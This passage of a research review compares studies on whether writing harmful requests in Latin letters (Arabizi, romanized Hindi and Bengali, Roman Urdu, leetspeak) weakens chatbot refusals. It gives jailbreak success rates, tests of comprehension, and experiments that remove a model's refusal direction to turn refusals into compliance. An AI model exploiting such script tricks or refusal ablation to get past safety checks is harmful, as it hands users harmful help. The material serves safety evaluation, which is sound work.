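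A second judge found specific, usable harmful content in 116 of all 12,000 replies, which also included replies to English and leetspeak requests. The per-model figures imply that 50 of these 116 replies answered requests in Arabizi, romanized Hindi or leetspeak and 66 answered requests in ordinary spelling, so unusual writing did not increase harmful help across these models as a group.

Ifebi and colleagues reported a 99% success rate against Llama 3.1 8B with romanized Hindi, counting every non-refusal as a success. In *Recoverable but Unused*, the same model gave specific harmful content in 9 of its 200 replies to romanized Hindi (4.5%), the highest rate for any model in a Latin-script form.

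The main test cut replies off at 96 tokens, so it could have missed harmful details that would have come later. But in a smaller test of five of the models with a 256-token limit, specific harmful content appeared in at most 4.0% of any model's replies to the rewritten requests.

The Bengali results probably differ for several reasons. The judges in *BanglaShield* used a looser standard of compliance, and its prompts cover a wider range of requests. At least four of its models also seem to have read romanized text much better.

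Results from Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in the Arabic and Hindi test, give some support to that last explanation. It refused 74% of the Arabizi requests, more than any other model, but it also gave 8 of the 15 specific harmful answers in Arabizi. A model that reads romanized text better can both refuse more requests and help with more of them, because fewer of its replies are off topic.

In romanized Hindi, by contrast, Gemma 3 27B gave specific harmful content in 2.0% of its replies, a lower rate than three smaller models. Reading ability alone evidently does not determine how much harmful help a model gives.

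### Evidence on stronger models

In the 2024 Arabic test by Al Ghanim and colleagues, GPT-4 gave more unsafe answers in all three Latin-script forms than in Arabic script. The four models that understood romanized Bengali better showed a similar rise.

There is little evidence on more recent leading models. Only one paired test, by Hassan and Hossain, includes such a model (Claude Opus 4.8), and its phrase search cannot measure harmful help.

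*ArabicDialectSafety* reports low rates of unsafe answers, but they come from a test that did not compare scripts. The test's automatic judge also agreed with a person on only 77.7% of a sample.

In the romanized Hindi test by Nawal and colleagues, four commercial models opened harmful web pages far more often when requests were written in Latin letters than in Devanagari. If each model, after opening a page, gave harmful answers as often as it did for Devanagari requests, the share of all requests ending in a harmful answer would rise from about 28% to 44%. The increase could be much smaller if the models opened the extra pages because they had not understood the requests.

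## What tests of the cause show about comprehension and safety data

Some models give more harmful help when requests are written in Latin letters and others give less, so comprehension and safety data probably both matter. How much each contributes affects whether developers should first improve a model's reading of romanized text or its safety training. Researchers have tried several ways to separate the two causes, and most of the results rule out neither cause.

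### Counting only the requests that a model understood

One method is to discard the replies in which a model misunderstood the request or merely translated it. Al Ghanim and colleagues sorted every reply by hand in their 2024 Arabic test, so their figures allow this calculation:

unsafe share = unsafe answers / (direct refusals + advice refusals + unsafe answers)

For GPT-4 in scholarly transliteration, the result is 12.12 / (13.27 + 22.50 + 12.12), or about 25%. The table gives the results for both models. "Requests left" is how many of the 520 requests remain after the exclusions.

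| Written form | GPT-4, requests left | GPT-4, unsafe share | Claude 3 Sonnet, requests left | Claude 3 Sonnet, unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 517 | 0.4% | 518 | 0% |
| Arabic script | 508 | 2.6% | 517 | 0.2% |
| Arabizi with digits | 107 | 16.8% | 243 | 4.1% |
| Arabizi without digits | 221 | 24.0% | 340 | 7.1% |
| Scholarly transliteration | 249 | 25.3% | 484 | 3.1% |

The shares rise sharply in all three Latin-script forms, which poor comprehension alone would not predict.

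However, the rows do not cover the same requests. GPT-4 dealt with 508 requests in Arabic script but only 107 in Arabizi with digits, and those 107 may be unusual. For example, a larger share of them may be mild requests that GPT-4 would answer in any script.

This selection effect has a calculable upper limit because all 520 requests appeared in every form. GPT-4 gave 13 unsafe answers in Arabic script. Even if all 13 were to requests that it also understood in transliteration, its unsafe share for those 249 requests would be only 5.2% in Arabic script, compared with 25.3% in transliteration. Selection therefore can't explain most of that increase. It could explain most of the increase for Arabizi with digits, where the limit is 13 of 107, or 12.1%, and the actual share was 16.8%.

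The results also depend on what counts as understanding. A model that translates a request has evidently understood at least part of it. If responses that only translate the request count as understanding, GPT-4's unsafe share falls to 17.0% in transliteration and 8.9% in Arabizi with digits, both still well above the 2.6% in Arabic script.

The 25% could include unsafe answers to requests that GPT-4 understood only partly, missing their harmful purpose. The published categories don't show how many.

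The same calculation gives a weaker result for the ten open models in *Recoverable but Unused*. They refused or addressed about 1,420 requests in Arabizi and romanized Hindi, and 49 of those replies (3.5%) contained specific harmful content. For English, Arabic and Hindi in their ordinary scripts, 66 of about 5,940 such replies (1.1%) did. But selection could explain the whole difference, because the 66 harmful replies might all have been to requests that the models also understood in Latin letters.

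### Testing comprehension without asking for a reply

A model's reply doesn't always show what it understood, so *Recoverable but Unused* tested comprehension separately with a multiple-choice question. Each model received a rewritten request and four possible meanings, with similar requests as the wrong options. The test recorded which answer letter the model rated most likely. The correct option appeared once in each position, because small models tend to favour one letter.

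When the options were in Arabic script, Qwen3 4B chose the right meaning of Arabizi requests 78.5% of the time. In the main test, it refused 5% of Arabizi requests and 94% of the same requests in Arabic script. Because it might have matched the sounds of the words without understanding them, a second version of the multiple-choice test gave the options in English. In that version, the models chose correctly at least 91% of the time when the request was in its native script.

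A model that guesses will still be right 25% of the time. If it knows a share *k* of the meanings and guesses the rest, then:

accuracy = k + 0.25 × (1 − k), so k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

The table shows the results with English options after this correction. "Relevant replies" are those that refused or addressed the same 50 requests in an ordinary conversation.

| Model | Arabizi, correct choices | Arabizi, corrected for guessing | Arabizi, relevant replies | Romanized Hindi, correct choices | Romanized Hindi, corrected for guessing | Romanized Hindi, relevant replies |
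|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0% | 41% | 32% | 61.5% | 49% | 44% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5% | 42% | 4% | 68.5% | 58% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.0% | 51% | 10% | 75.5% | 67% | 22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.0% | 51% | 16% | 70.5% | 61% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 34% | 20% | 47.0% | 29% | 32% |

The paper compares the uncorrected scores with the relevant replies and finds a gap for every model in both languages. After the correction, the gap disappears for Llama in Hindi and shrinks to about 5 points for Gemma, but it is still 33 to 45 points for the three Qwen models. These models can often identify what a request means but seldom use that meaning when they reply.

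Across Arabizi, romanized Hindi and leetspeak, the models refused 18% of the requests whose meaning they had identified and 8% of the others. Neither explanation predicts this in its simple form. If refusal followed automatically from understanding, the models should have refused close to 90% of the requests they understood, which is roughly the typical rate in native script. If they had understood the requests and simply lacked safety training for them, they should have given much more harmful help, but most of their replies were off topic.

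But choosing a meaning from four options is easier than working it out alone, so a model might pass such a test and still misunderstand a request. The off-topic replies may therefore be comprehension failures, and the paper describes them as a failure to recover the meaning during normal generation.

Another of its results supports the comprehension explanation. Across the ten models, those that gave relevant replies to more of the harmless Arabizi requests also refused more of the harmful ones (a correlation of 0.96 between the two rates). But there were only ten models, of different sizes and generations, and the ones that read Arabizi better may also have had better safety training.

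### Converting the request before answering it

If poor comprehension causes the problem, making a request easier to read should help. Al Ghanim and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with the 520 requests in scholarly transliteration. They changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The new prompt told GPT-4 to identify the form of writing in each request, convert it to the language's usual form, translate it into English, and then answer in the original language.

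| Outcome | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 13.27% | 49.80% |
| Advice refusal | 22.50% | 33.46% |
| Mere translation | 23.46% | 0.38% |
| Misunderstanding | 28.65% | 15.58% |
| Unsafe answer | 12.12% | 0.77% |

GPT-4's unsafe answers fell from 63 to 4, or from 25.3% to 0.9% of the requests it either refused or answered unsafely.

Misunderstandings fell by almost half, so GPT-4 may have refused more because it now understood what the requests were about, as the comprehension explanation holds. Al Ghanim and colleagues noticed wrong words in some of its conversions and suggest that such errors can lead to unsafe answers, so their prompt told GPT-4 to use its knowledge of sounds and of which words usually occur together. Without that instruction, there were 6 unsafe answers instead of 4, a difference too small to mean much.

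The coverage explanation fits the result equally well, because translation also moves the request into English, the language that safety training covers best. The 0.9% is closer to GPT-4's share in English (0.4%) than to its share in Arabic script (2.6%). The detailed instructions may also have made GPT-4 more cautious in general. The test used only harmful requests, so it would not have revealed needless refusals.

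*Recoverable but Unused* had each model rewrite the romanized request in the language's native script, without using English, and then gave the model its own version as a new request. The table shows refusal rates for 50 harmful requests in each language.

| Model | Hindi: romanized | Hindi: after conversion | Hindi: original Devanagari | Arabic: Arabizi | Arabic: after conversion | Arabic: original Arabic script |
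|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34% | 86% | 100% | 26% | 32% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32% | 66% | 84% | 10% | 20% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56% | 78% | 98% | 48% | 54% | 98% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30% | 62% | 92% | 18% | 16% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 14% | 44% | 90% | 6% | 0% | 94% |

Conversion helped every model in Hindi and made little difference in Arabic. The romanized Hindi followed a fixed letter table, and the models' conversions were close to the original text, with a character similarity of 0.85 to 0.92 (1 is identical). The similarity was only 0.45 to 0.80 for Arabizi. A model sometimes turned a harmful word into an innocent one and then gave a harmless answer to the wrong request.

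For Arabizi, this looks like a comprehension problem. Qwen3 4B could usually pick the right meaning when the options were in Arabic script, but after writing its own version it refused none of the 50 requests. The Hindi result is as ambiguous as GPT-4's. The conversion may have helped the models understand the request, or it may have put a request they already understood into a script in which they had learned to refuse.

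The triage test by Khullar and colleagues is useful here because it did not involve refusals. Converting the romanized messages into native script improved accuracy more than translating them into English did.

| Input | GPT-4o, weighted F1 | Qwen3 80B, weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Romanized messages | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| The same messages in English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| The same messages in native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

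Models judge medical urgency better after conversion, and a lack of romanized refusals in safety training can't explain that improvement. So when conversion restores refusals, that alone is not evidence of a gap in the safety data.

Converting the script is also an unreliable remedy. Khullar and colleagues tried a prompt that told the model to convert and tidy up every message, then reason step by step. GPT-4o identified 51.7% of emergencies in romanized messages with this prompt, down from 64.3% without it. It also missed more emergencies in native-script messages, so the tidying or the extra reasoning may explain the drop better than the change of script does.

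Converting only the messages that the model first classified as too vague worked better. With this method, GPT-4o identified 69.3% of emergencies in romanized messages, and Qwen3 80B identified 71.5%, up from 63.9%. But a harmful request that the model classified as innocent rather than too vague would not be converted, and in *BanglaShield* the models labelled most unsafe romanized prompts as safe.

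### Changing the safety examples

Training the same model with and without romanized safety examples tests the coverage explanation more directly. *BanglaShield* includes such an experiment, though with a guard model rather than a chatbot. The researchers trained MuRIL, a small language model for Indian languages that had already seen transliterated text in pretraining, to sort prompts into the benchmark's four levels of harm.

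They used 7,172 labelled prompts, either in one written form or in all three. The table shows macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four levels.

| Written form used in training | Tested on Bengali script | Tested on code-mixed text | Tested on Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Code-mixed only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Latin letters only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
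| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

The classifier trained on Bengali script lost more than half its score when the same kinds of prompts were written in Latin letters. Training on all three forms almost removed the gap, without lowering the score on Bengali script.

That result alone could still reflect poor comprehension, since the romanized examples might have taught the model to read romanized Bengali as well as to classify it. Poor comprehension less easily explains why the classifier trained only on Latin letters scored 44.7 on Bengali script, since the version trained on Bengali script shows that the underlying model can handle that script well. This classifier, at least, largely failed to apply what it learned about harm in one script to the other.

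The same may not be true of a chat model. The classifier has 237 million parameters, far fewer than the chat models in the benchmark, and it learned only to choose one of four labels, which it could do largely by recognising familiar strings of letters. Most of the safe examples were customer complaints built from fixed templates, so it could learn to spot the templates without learning much about safety, and that would not help it in another script. A program romanized both the training and the test prompts, so their spelling was probably more consistent than people's. Each version of the classifier was trained only once.

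Chat models do seem to transfer more, since Zbib and colleagues found that training in standard Arabic also raised refusals in Arabizi. But they did not test how much adding Arabizi examples would help.

Existing guard models also had trouble with romanized Bengali. PolyGuard missed 32.7% of unsafe prompts in Bengali script and 60.4% in Latin letters, and IndicGuard missed 30.3% and 62.9%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer in Latin letters (51.8%, compared with 57.3% in Bengali script), but it flagged 19.8% of safe prompts in Latin letters, compared with 1.0% in Bengali script. These failures could come from either cause, because nobody checked what the guards had understood.

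The guards still helped in a simulation that put them in front of the six chat models. PolyGuard and IndicGuard each lowered average harmful compliance from 34.0% to about 23% for prompts in Latin letters. For prompts in Bengali script, PolyGuard lowered it from 35.8% to 19.6% and IndicGuard lowered it to 16.5%, but both also blocked more than 60% of the merely offensive prompts, which a model should answer under the benchmark's rules.

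### Whether the model's internal representation carries the meaning

With open models, researchers can also examine activations, the numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) used them to test whether a model represents a word's meaning the same way in both scripts.

Researchers had Gemma 2 9B translate a Hindi word into Italian and copied the activations at the end of that word. They then inserted these activations into a second run, in which the model was translating a different word from Malayalam into Italian. If the output switched to the Italian for the Hindi word, the copied activations must have carried that word's meaning. The method worked almost equally well whether the Hindi word was in Devanagari or Latin letters. The output probabilities for the two scripts differed by a KL divergence of less than 0.01, where 0 means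 identical.

This result supports the first half of the coverage explanation, that models can understand romanized text. But the test used single, simple words. A program produced the Latin spellings, and each prompt included five worked examples of the translation task. A model could pass this test and still misunderstand a long request with irregular spelling.

Studies of whole sentences found larger differences. Verma and colleagues found that the two scripts activated largely different internal units. *Recoverable but Unused* compared the 100 most active features, which are recurring patterns that a second network extracts from the activations. An ordinary request and its rewritten form shared 21% to 54% of these features, while paraphrases in the same script shared 59% to 77%. The features changed as much for harmless requests as for harmful ones.

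These findings are compatible if a model represents a sentence's meaning and its script separately. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) gives some evidence that it does. In the models it studied, the scripts of one language became easier to tell apart across successive layers, yet a single adjustment to the activations could change the output's script without changing its meaning. If so, refusal could depend on the meaning, the script or both.

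### Whether the refusal signal responds to romanized text

Researchers study refusal by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages is called the refusal direction. In many models, removing this direction from the activations makes the model stop refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that models use much the same refusal direction in different languages. But in many of those languages, the models separated harmful prompts from harmless ones poorly at the layer where refusal begins. The paper describes this as a key reason why attacks in other languages succeed.

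Two later studies qualify this. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) extracted refusal directions from English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The English and Belarusian directions affected refusals in all four languages, though the Belarusian one had a weaker effect in Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no measurable effect, even in the language each came from.

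*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models could often distinguish harmful from harmless prompts internally and still fail to refuse. It argues that a small amount of calibration in the target language can repair this failure, but that a model that does not represent the harm at all needs better representations first. The first failure closely matches the coverage explanation, and the second matches the comprehension explanation. However, all three studies compared languages, not scripts.

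*Recoverable but Unused* took the refusal direction from requests in Arabic script and tested it on romanized text by removing it while models answered Arabizi requests they had previously refused.

| Model | Written form | Refusals tested | Share that became compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Arabizi | 17 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Arabizi | 29 | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Arabizi | 38 | 45% |
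| Gemma 2 9B | Leetspeak | 41 | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Leetspeak | 46 | 0% |

Removing a random direction had no effect on any of them. So when these Gemma models refuse an Arabizi request, they rely at least partly on the same signal as in Arabic script. This is further evidence against the strict version of the coverage explanation, in which refusal is tied to the script. But the test covers only requests that the models had refused, so it doesn't answer the important question of why the signal was too weak for the others.

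Removing the direction taken from ordinary English had much less effect for leetspeak. The paper suggests that once a model reads a rewritten form well, its refusals depend on something other than that direction, and that safety training in more scripts would help in that case.

The evidence for this is limited. It comes from English with swapped characters, and for Llama 3.2 3B the method was weak even in ordinary English, where it removed at most 30% of refusals. Gemma 3 27B does not fit the pattern well. It gave relevant replies to 88% of Arabizi requests, close to Gemma 2 9B's 90% for leetspeak requests, but removing the usual direction still ended 45% of Gemma 3 27B's refusals.

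Another experiment copied activations from the last token of a native-script request into a run with the rewritten request. In most cases, activations from an unrelated harmful request restored refusal about as well as those from the matching one. Restoring refusal may therefore depend more on a general signal of harm than on the details of the request. However, activations at the last token may already encode the decision to refuse, in which case the experiment transferred that decision rather than an understanding of the harm.

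Ifebi and colleagues argue more definitely that romanization destroys a model's representation of harm before the refusal direction can activate. This is the comprehension explanation, stated in terms of the model's internals. But their main measurements come from ordinary translations in each language's standard script, and they describe the link to behaviour as correlational.

Simple classifiers could usually separate harmful from harmless prompts in those translations using only the model's activations, except in the languages with the least training text. A similar test on romanized requests would support the coverage explanation only if the activations showed a clear sign of harm in requests that the model then answered.

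## How many people write to chatbots this way, and whether test prompts resemble what they write

A program produced most of the romanized prompts in these experiments. The results apply to everyday use only if many people write to chatbots in Latin letters and what they type resembles the test prompts.

Deliberate misuse doesn't depend on how common romanized writing is, because a single user can choose to switch to Latin letters. Al Ghanim and colleagues point out that an Arabic speaker who knows the English alphabet can do this with no extra effort, whereas earlier cipher attacks required more knowledge than most users have.

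### Messages to a health service in India

The best measurement comes from the maternal-health service that Khullar and colleagues studied. Of the 3,153 WhatsApp messages in their sample, 1,774 (56%) were romanized. Without the 321 English messages, the romanized share was 63%, and it varied widely between languages.

| Language | Messages in native script | Messages in Latin letters | Romanized share |
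|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 158 | 702 | 82% |
| Telugu | 140 | 383 | 73% |
| Punjabi | 129 | 227 | 64% |
| Kannada | 253 | 210 | 45% |
| Nepali | 125 | 87 | 41% |
| Marathi | 253 | 165 | 39% |

The paper's text gives 83% for Hindi, but its own counts work out at 82%.

The 56% is the share in a sample, not in all the messages the service received. The researchers chose the sample from about 133,000 conversations to cover every language and a range of message lengths, so the figure depends on how many messages they took in each language. A sample mostly in Hindi would have put it closer to 80%, and one mostly in Marathi closer to 40%. The shares within each language are more informative, although selecting by message length could have shifted those too.

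Khullar and colleagues nevertheless apply the 56% to all 41 million people the organisation's programmes have reached since 2014, which gives about 23 million. They then multiply that by an average performance loss of 8.6% to get nearly 2 million extra errors. This projection is rough because it assumes that everyone the programmes reached would send a message and would write as the people in the sample did.

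These users typed their questions into a chat interface, which resembles using a chatbot more than posting on social media does. But they asked about health, and people who ask for help with fraud or weapons may romanize at a different rate.

### Where only estimates exist

Khullar and colleagues say that no earlier benchmark had measured how common romanized text is in real user interactions outside social media. Other papers often call it common without giving a count. For example, Sharma and colleagues write that hundreds of millions of Indians use romanized text with digital services, including language models. The only shares they cite are Khullar and colleagues' figures for Hindi and Telugu.

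The estimate is plausible. Hindi has about 600 million speakers, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint test of AI agents by government institutes. If a third of them regularly typed it in Latin letters, that would already be 200 million people. But that number would include people who don't use chatbots, so it is little help in estimating how many romanized messages chatbots receive.

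The evidence for Urdu and Arabic is even less exact because it consists of descriptions, not measured shares. *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models* (Jamil and Rafi, 2026) describes Roman Urdu as widely used across South Asia and in diaspora communities, particularly for emotional and sensitive subjects. Al Ghanim and colleagues write that young Arabic speakers widely use Arabizi, mostly when texting.

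Kumar and colleagues likewise call romanized text widespread on social media in India. They list 40 Latin spellings of the Assamese word for "Assamese" and 16 of a Bengali word meaning "through". These counts show how varied romanized spelling is, but they don't measure how often people romanize.

Even a precise figure for social media would not show how common romanized writing is in messages to chatbots. Someone who writes to friends in Roman Urdu may do the same with a chatbot, or may switch to English because they expect better answers.

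India is second only to the United States in use of both ChatGPT and Claude, according to *India's AI ambitions hinge on closing the country's vast language divide* (2026), a Bloomberg report in ThePrint. Even if only a small share of Indian users wrote in romanized text, that would be many people. But the article also describes a strong preference for voice in South Asia, and quotes a data company's co-founder as saying that the region "uses voice for everything". If a service converts speech to text, its software, rather than the speaker, determines which script the language model receives.

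### Why language counts miss romanized text

*Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) applied an automatic language detector to ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. It found 45 languages, and over 70% of the conversations were in English. Hindi, Arabic, Urdu and Bengali were not among the top five languages, and the other 40 languages together made up only 12.1%.

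WildChat is a larger collection, with over a million logs in 68 languages. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) uses it to study what people do with chatbots in different languages, but cautions that WildChat also does not capture real-world use well.

A count of languages doesn't show how much of the Hindi was in Latin letters, and it may leave out most of the romanized Hindi. A language detector trained on Hindi only in Devanagari will probably label a romanized message as English or another language that uses Latin letters.

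In Khullar and colleagues' sample, only 158 of 860 Hindi messages were in Devanagari. If chatbot users wrote the same way, a detector that recognised only Devanagari would miss 82% of their Hindi messages.

Detecting romanized Hindi is hard even for a program designed to do it. *KiranaBench* identifies the language of each email so that a simulated supplier can reject any it cannot read. If an email is mainly in Latin letters, the program checks each word against a fixed list of romanized Hindi words. It labels the email Hinglish if at least a tenth of the words match, and English otherwise.

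The designers had to leave eight Hindi words, including *main*, *do*, *hum* and *hi*, off the list because they are also English words. They also had to make the program ignore product codes, quantities and form labels. Before that change, it classified Hinglish order forms as English because so few of the words were Hindi.

A fixed list also misses unexpected spellings, so the most informal messages are the easiest to overlook. The pregnancy question from Khullar and colleagues' study contains *krna*, *chaiye* and *ni*, and a list with only the more usual *karna*, *chahiye* and *nahi* would match none of them.

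A detector can also assign such text to an unrelated language. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) asked people at four universities in India, Nigeria and Ghana to write prompts that would make image generators fail, using whatever languages they preferred. Automatic detection found between 25 and 55 languages at each site, with Japanese and Indonesian among the most frequent. It is more likely that the detector misidentified the language of short prompts containing local words than that so many students wrote in Japanese.

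The same analysis found that about 20% of the prompts switched languages within a sentence. But it found 42% in an earlier online contest, where an estimated 57% of participants were from North America, so neither figure reliably measures everyday code-mixing. The organisers also trained the participants and encouraged them to draw on their local culture, and ordinary users of an image generator would not get that training or encouragement.

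### How researchers produced their prompts

Test prompts can differ from real messages in content and spelling. The table compares several studies. It includes *RupeeBias* (2026) because a person wrote its Hinglish prompts, although it tests for bias in economic guidance, not for refusals.

| Study | Original text | Source of the Latin spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ghanim and colleagues, Arabic | Harmful requests translated from English | Letter table |
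| Hassan and Hossain, Bengali | Prompts from existing datasets | Transliteration rules |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 12 languages | Mostly Wikipedia text with manipulative instructions | Transliteration engine |
| *BanglaShield*, Bengali | Prompts from existing datasets | Language model |
| Jamil and Rafi, Urdu | 400 statements created for the test | Machine-assisted drafts reviewed by three bilingual speakers |
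| *RupeeBias*, Hindi with English | Profiles and questions created for the test | One bilingual speaker, with two reviewers |
| Khullar and colleagues, six languages | Messages to a health service | The people who sent them |

The Wikipedia passages are the least like chat. Each was between 400 and 1,200 characters long before Pattnayak and Chowdhuri added any instructions, and few people would type an encyclopedia passage that long in romanized Urdu. Neither the text nor the spelling of the prompts came from chatbot users, although the paper says the prompts capture authentic patterns of interaction.

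The prompts in *BanglaShield* are shorter, at 23.6 words on average. The language model that romanized them changed only the script, so they keep the wording of the source datasets, much of which comes from English. A language model can at least supply the vowels a Bengali speaker would type, because it has seen how people spell. The researchers acknowledge that the result may still differ from natural romanization.

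Jamil and Rafi's three reviewers checked that the sentences were authentic Roman Urdu and meant the same as the English. The researchers then lightly adjusted the spelling to remove extreme inconsistencies. The resulting text is probably more natural than a program's output but tidier than real messages. The researchers acknowledge that 400 constructed statements may not capture the full variety of Roman Urdu.

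For *RupeeBias*, a native Hindi–English speaker wrote sentences that followed Hinglish syntax instead of translating English word for word. Two other speakers then judged whether the mix of Hindi and English was natural, particularly for technical, salary and workplace terms. One example is a question about a client who wants a "basic Android app with login and user dashboard", with Hindi words around the English phrase. A program that transliterates formal Hindi would produce this mixture only if the original already contained the English words.

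### What a letter table does to ordinary words

Arabic script omits short vowels, so Al Ghanim and colleagues' letter table omits them too. The three-letter word حلو ("sweet") becomes *7lw*, but many people would type *7elw* or *helw*.

Something similar happens in Bengali, where a consonant can carry a vowel that has no letter of its own. Hassan and Hossain's rules often left this vowel out, producing *onugrh* instead of *onugroho*, part of a phrase meaning "please".

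| Word | Meaning | Output of the table or rules | What a person might type |
|---|---|---|---|
| حلو | sweet | 7lw | 7elw, helw |
| طويل | tall | 6wyl | taweel, 6aweel |
| قلم | pen | 8lm | 2alam, qalam |
| অনুগ্রহ | kindness | onugrh | onugroho |
| প্রম্পট | prompt | prmpt | prompt |

The last row shows a different problem. Bengali has borrowed the English word "prompt" and spells it in Bengali letters. Converting those letters one by one produces *prmpt*, while a person typing in Latin letters would probably use the English spelling. The conversion therefore replaces a word that a model would easily recognise with a misspelling that is harder to recognise.

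People also leave out vowels, as in *krna*, and one of the datasets that Kumar and colleagues used has many omitted vowels and shortened words. But people do this inconsistently. Kumar and colleagues' spellings of the Hindi for "Indian" include *bhrtiya*, which drops the first two vowels, and *bhaaratiy*, which doubles the first. A letter table leaves out the same vowels every time, even in rare words that a person would probably spell out to help the reader.

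The Arabic prompts also use vocabulary that is unusual in Arabizi, because they began as formal Arabic and people normally write Arabizi the way they speak. An Egyptian typing "now" would probably write *dilwa2ti*, an Egyptian word, rather than respell the formal *al-an*.

Al Ghanim and colleagues used their own table to keep the spelling consistent. This makes the experiment easier to repeat, but it removes the variation that makes real Arabizi difficult. Hassan and Hossain acknowledge that their rule-based forms may also understate the diversity of natural Bengali.

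### How unnatural spelling affects the results

A model understands a smaller share of requests when the spelling is harder to read. The next table shows a hypothetical model that helps with 10% of the romanized requests it understands, refuses the other 90%, and gives useless replies to requests it doesn't understand.

| Source of the romanized prompts | Requests understood | Refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
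|---|---|---|---|
| Letter table | 40% | 36% | 4% |
| People | 70% | 63% | 7% |
| Language model | 85% | 76.5% | 8.5% |

Using the letter table makes both refusals and harmful answers look rarer than they would be for real messages. Prompts from a language model make both look more common if their spelling is more readable than people's. If the model helped with a share other than 10%, the rates would change but stay in the same order.

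Al Ghanim and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Both models understood Arabizi better without digits, and GPT-4 refused more of the requests written without digits but also gave unsafe answers to more of them.

Khullar and colleagues' data suggests that prompts written by a language model are easier to read than people's messages. GPT-4o wrote the romanized HealthBench prompts, and in all six languages, misunderstandings caused a smaller share of Qwen's errors on those prompts than on the real messages.

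| Language | Errors due to misunderstanding, GPT-4o's romanized prompts | Errors due to misunderstanding, real romanized messages |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 8% | 27% |
| Punjabi | 18% | 53% |
| Marathi | 34% | 61% |
| Nepali | 39% | 66% |
| Kannada | 70% | 81% |
| Telugu | 69% | 74% |

The two sets contained different health questions, so spelling may not explain the whole gap. Real messages can be vague or leave out details in any script.

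On this reasoning, the tests that used letter tables probably exaggerate the drop in refusals and understate how often a model would help with a harmful request that a person typed. *BanglaShield* may do the reverse, so the modest rise in harmful compliance it reports for the stronger models could be somewhat larger than everyday Banglish would produce.

However, if damaged spelling hides only the word that reveals a harmful purpose, the model might help more often than it would with natural spelling. The balance between these effects may vary by model.

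### Romanized text in government and company tests

Government tests have paid more attention to language than to script. The joint test by Vij and colleagues covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, but none of this report's four languages. Its list has no separate entry for Telugu in Latin letters, although 73% of the Telugu messages in Khullar and colleagues' sample were romanized.

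The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts for the exercise, and native speakers checked the translations. The institutes concluded that literal translation was not enough and that prompts should suit each language's culture. Mixing languages is a normal way to write for many users in India, but the institutes listed it as a problem because English names left in translated prompts could make a safety test less effective.

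The later government test of AI agents did include Hindi. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the Hindi chapter by Singapore's AI safety institute describes the language as written in Devanagari and notes that a Hinglish mix is common in conversation and software development. The translators kept tool names and some brand names, such as Airtel, in Latin letters, and spelled some other English words phonetically. These choices reflect how Hindi speakers use English words, but they don't test Hindi typed in Latin letters, because the Hindi words themselves stayed in Devanagari.

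ThePrint reports that OpenAI introduced a framework in 2025 for evaluating AI systems on Indian culture and language. A model could do well on such an evaluation and still respond differently to the same harmful request when it is written in Latin letters instead of Devanagari.

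## Missed signs of distress in Roman Urdu

Most of the tests so far are built around a user who wants help with something harmful. If models miss warning signs written in Latin letters, the problem also affects people who have no wish to misuse them. Someone who tells a chatbot in Roman Urdu that they no longer want to live may have no idea that their spelling affects how the model responds.

Jamil and Rafi tested this with the Roman Urdu Adversarial Benchmark, which they published in March 2026. Its 400 messages fall into four categories: passive suicidal thoughts (a wish to be dead without a plan to act on it), psychological distress, threats or intimidation, and coercion or emotional manipulation. Each message appears in English, in Roman Urdu mixed with English, and in pure Roman Urdu.

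Seven models judged whether each message showed a safety risk. The English instructions listed the kinds of risk to look for, including indirect signs of suicidal thoughts, and allowed only "YES" or "NO" as an answer. The score is recall, which here is the share of messages that got a "YES", because every message in the benchmark is meant to show a risk.

The largest drops were for passive suicidal thoughts. The table gives two models' recall in that category, with estimated 95% confidence intervals that assume 100 messages per category.

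| Model | English | Mixed Roman Urdu | Pure Roman Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.81 (0.72–0.87) | 0.30 (0.22–0.40) | 0.53 (0.43–0.62) |
| Grok's reasoning model | 0.97 (0.92–0.99) | 0.69 (0.59–0.77) | 0.88 (0.80–0.93) |

Claude missed about one in five messages in English, nearly half in pure Roman Urdu and 70% in the mixed version. Its three intervals do not overlap, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Grok's intervals for English and pure Roman Urdu overlap slightly, but its 9-point loss is harder to attribute to chance because the messages had the same meaning in both forms.

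Passive suicidal thoughts are hard to spot in any language. Li, Yang and colleagues point out in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* that people often express such thoughts in subtle or conflicted ways in private conversation. A threat usually contains a violent word, but a person can express a wish not to wake up tomorrow entirely in ordinary words. If a model misreads one of those words, it may miss the only sign of danger.

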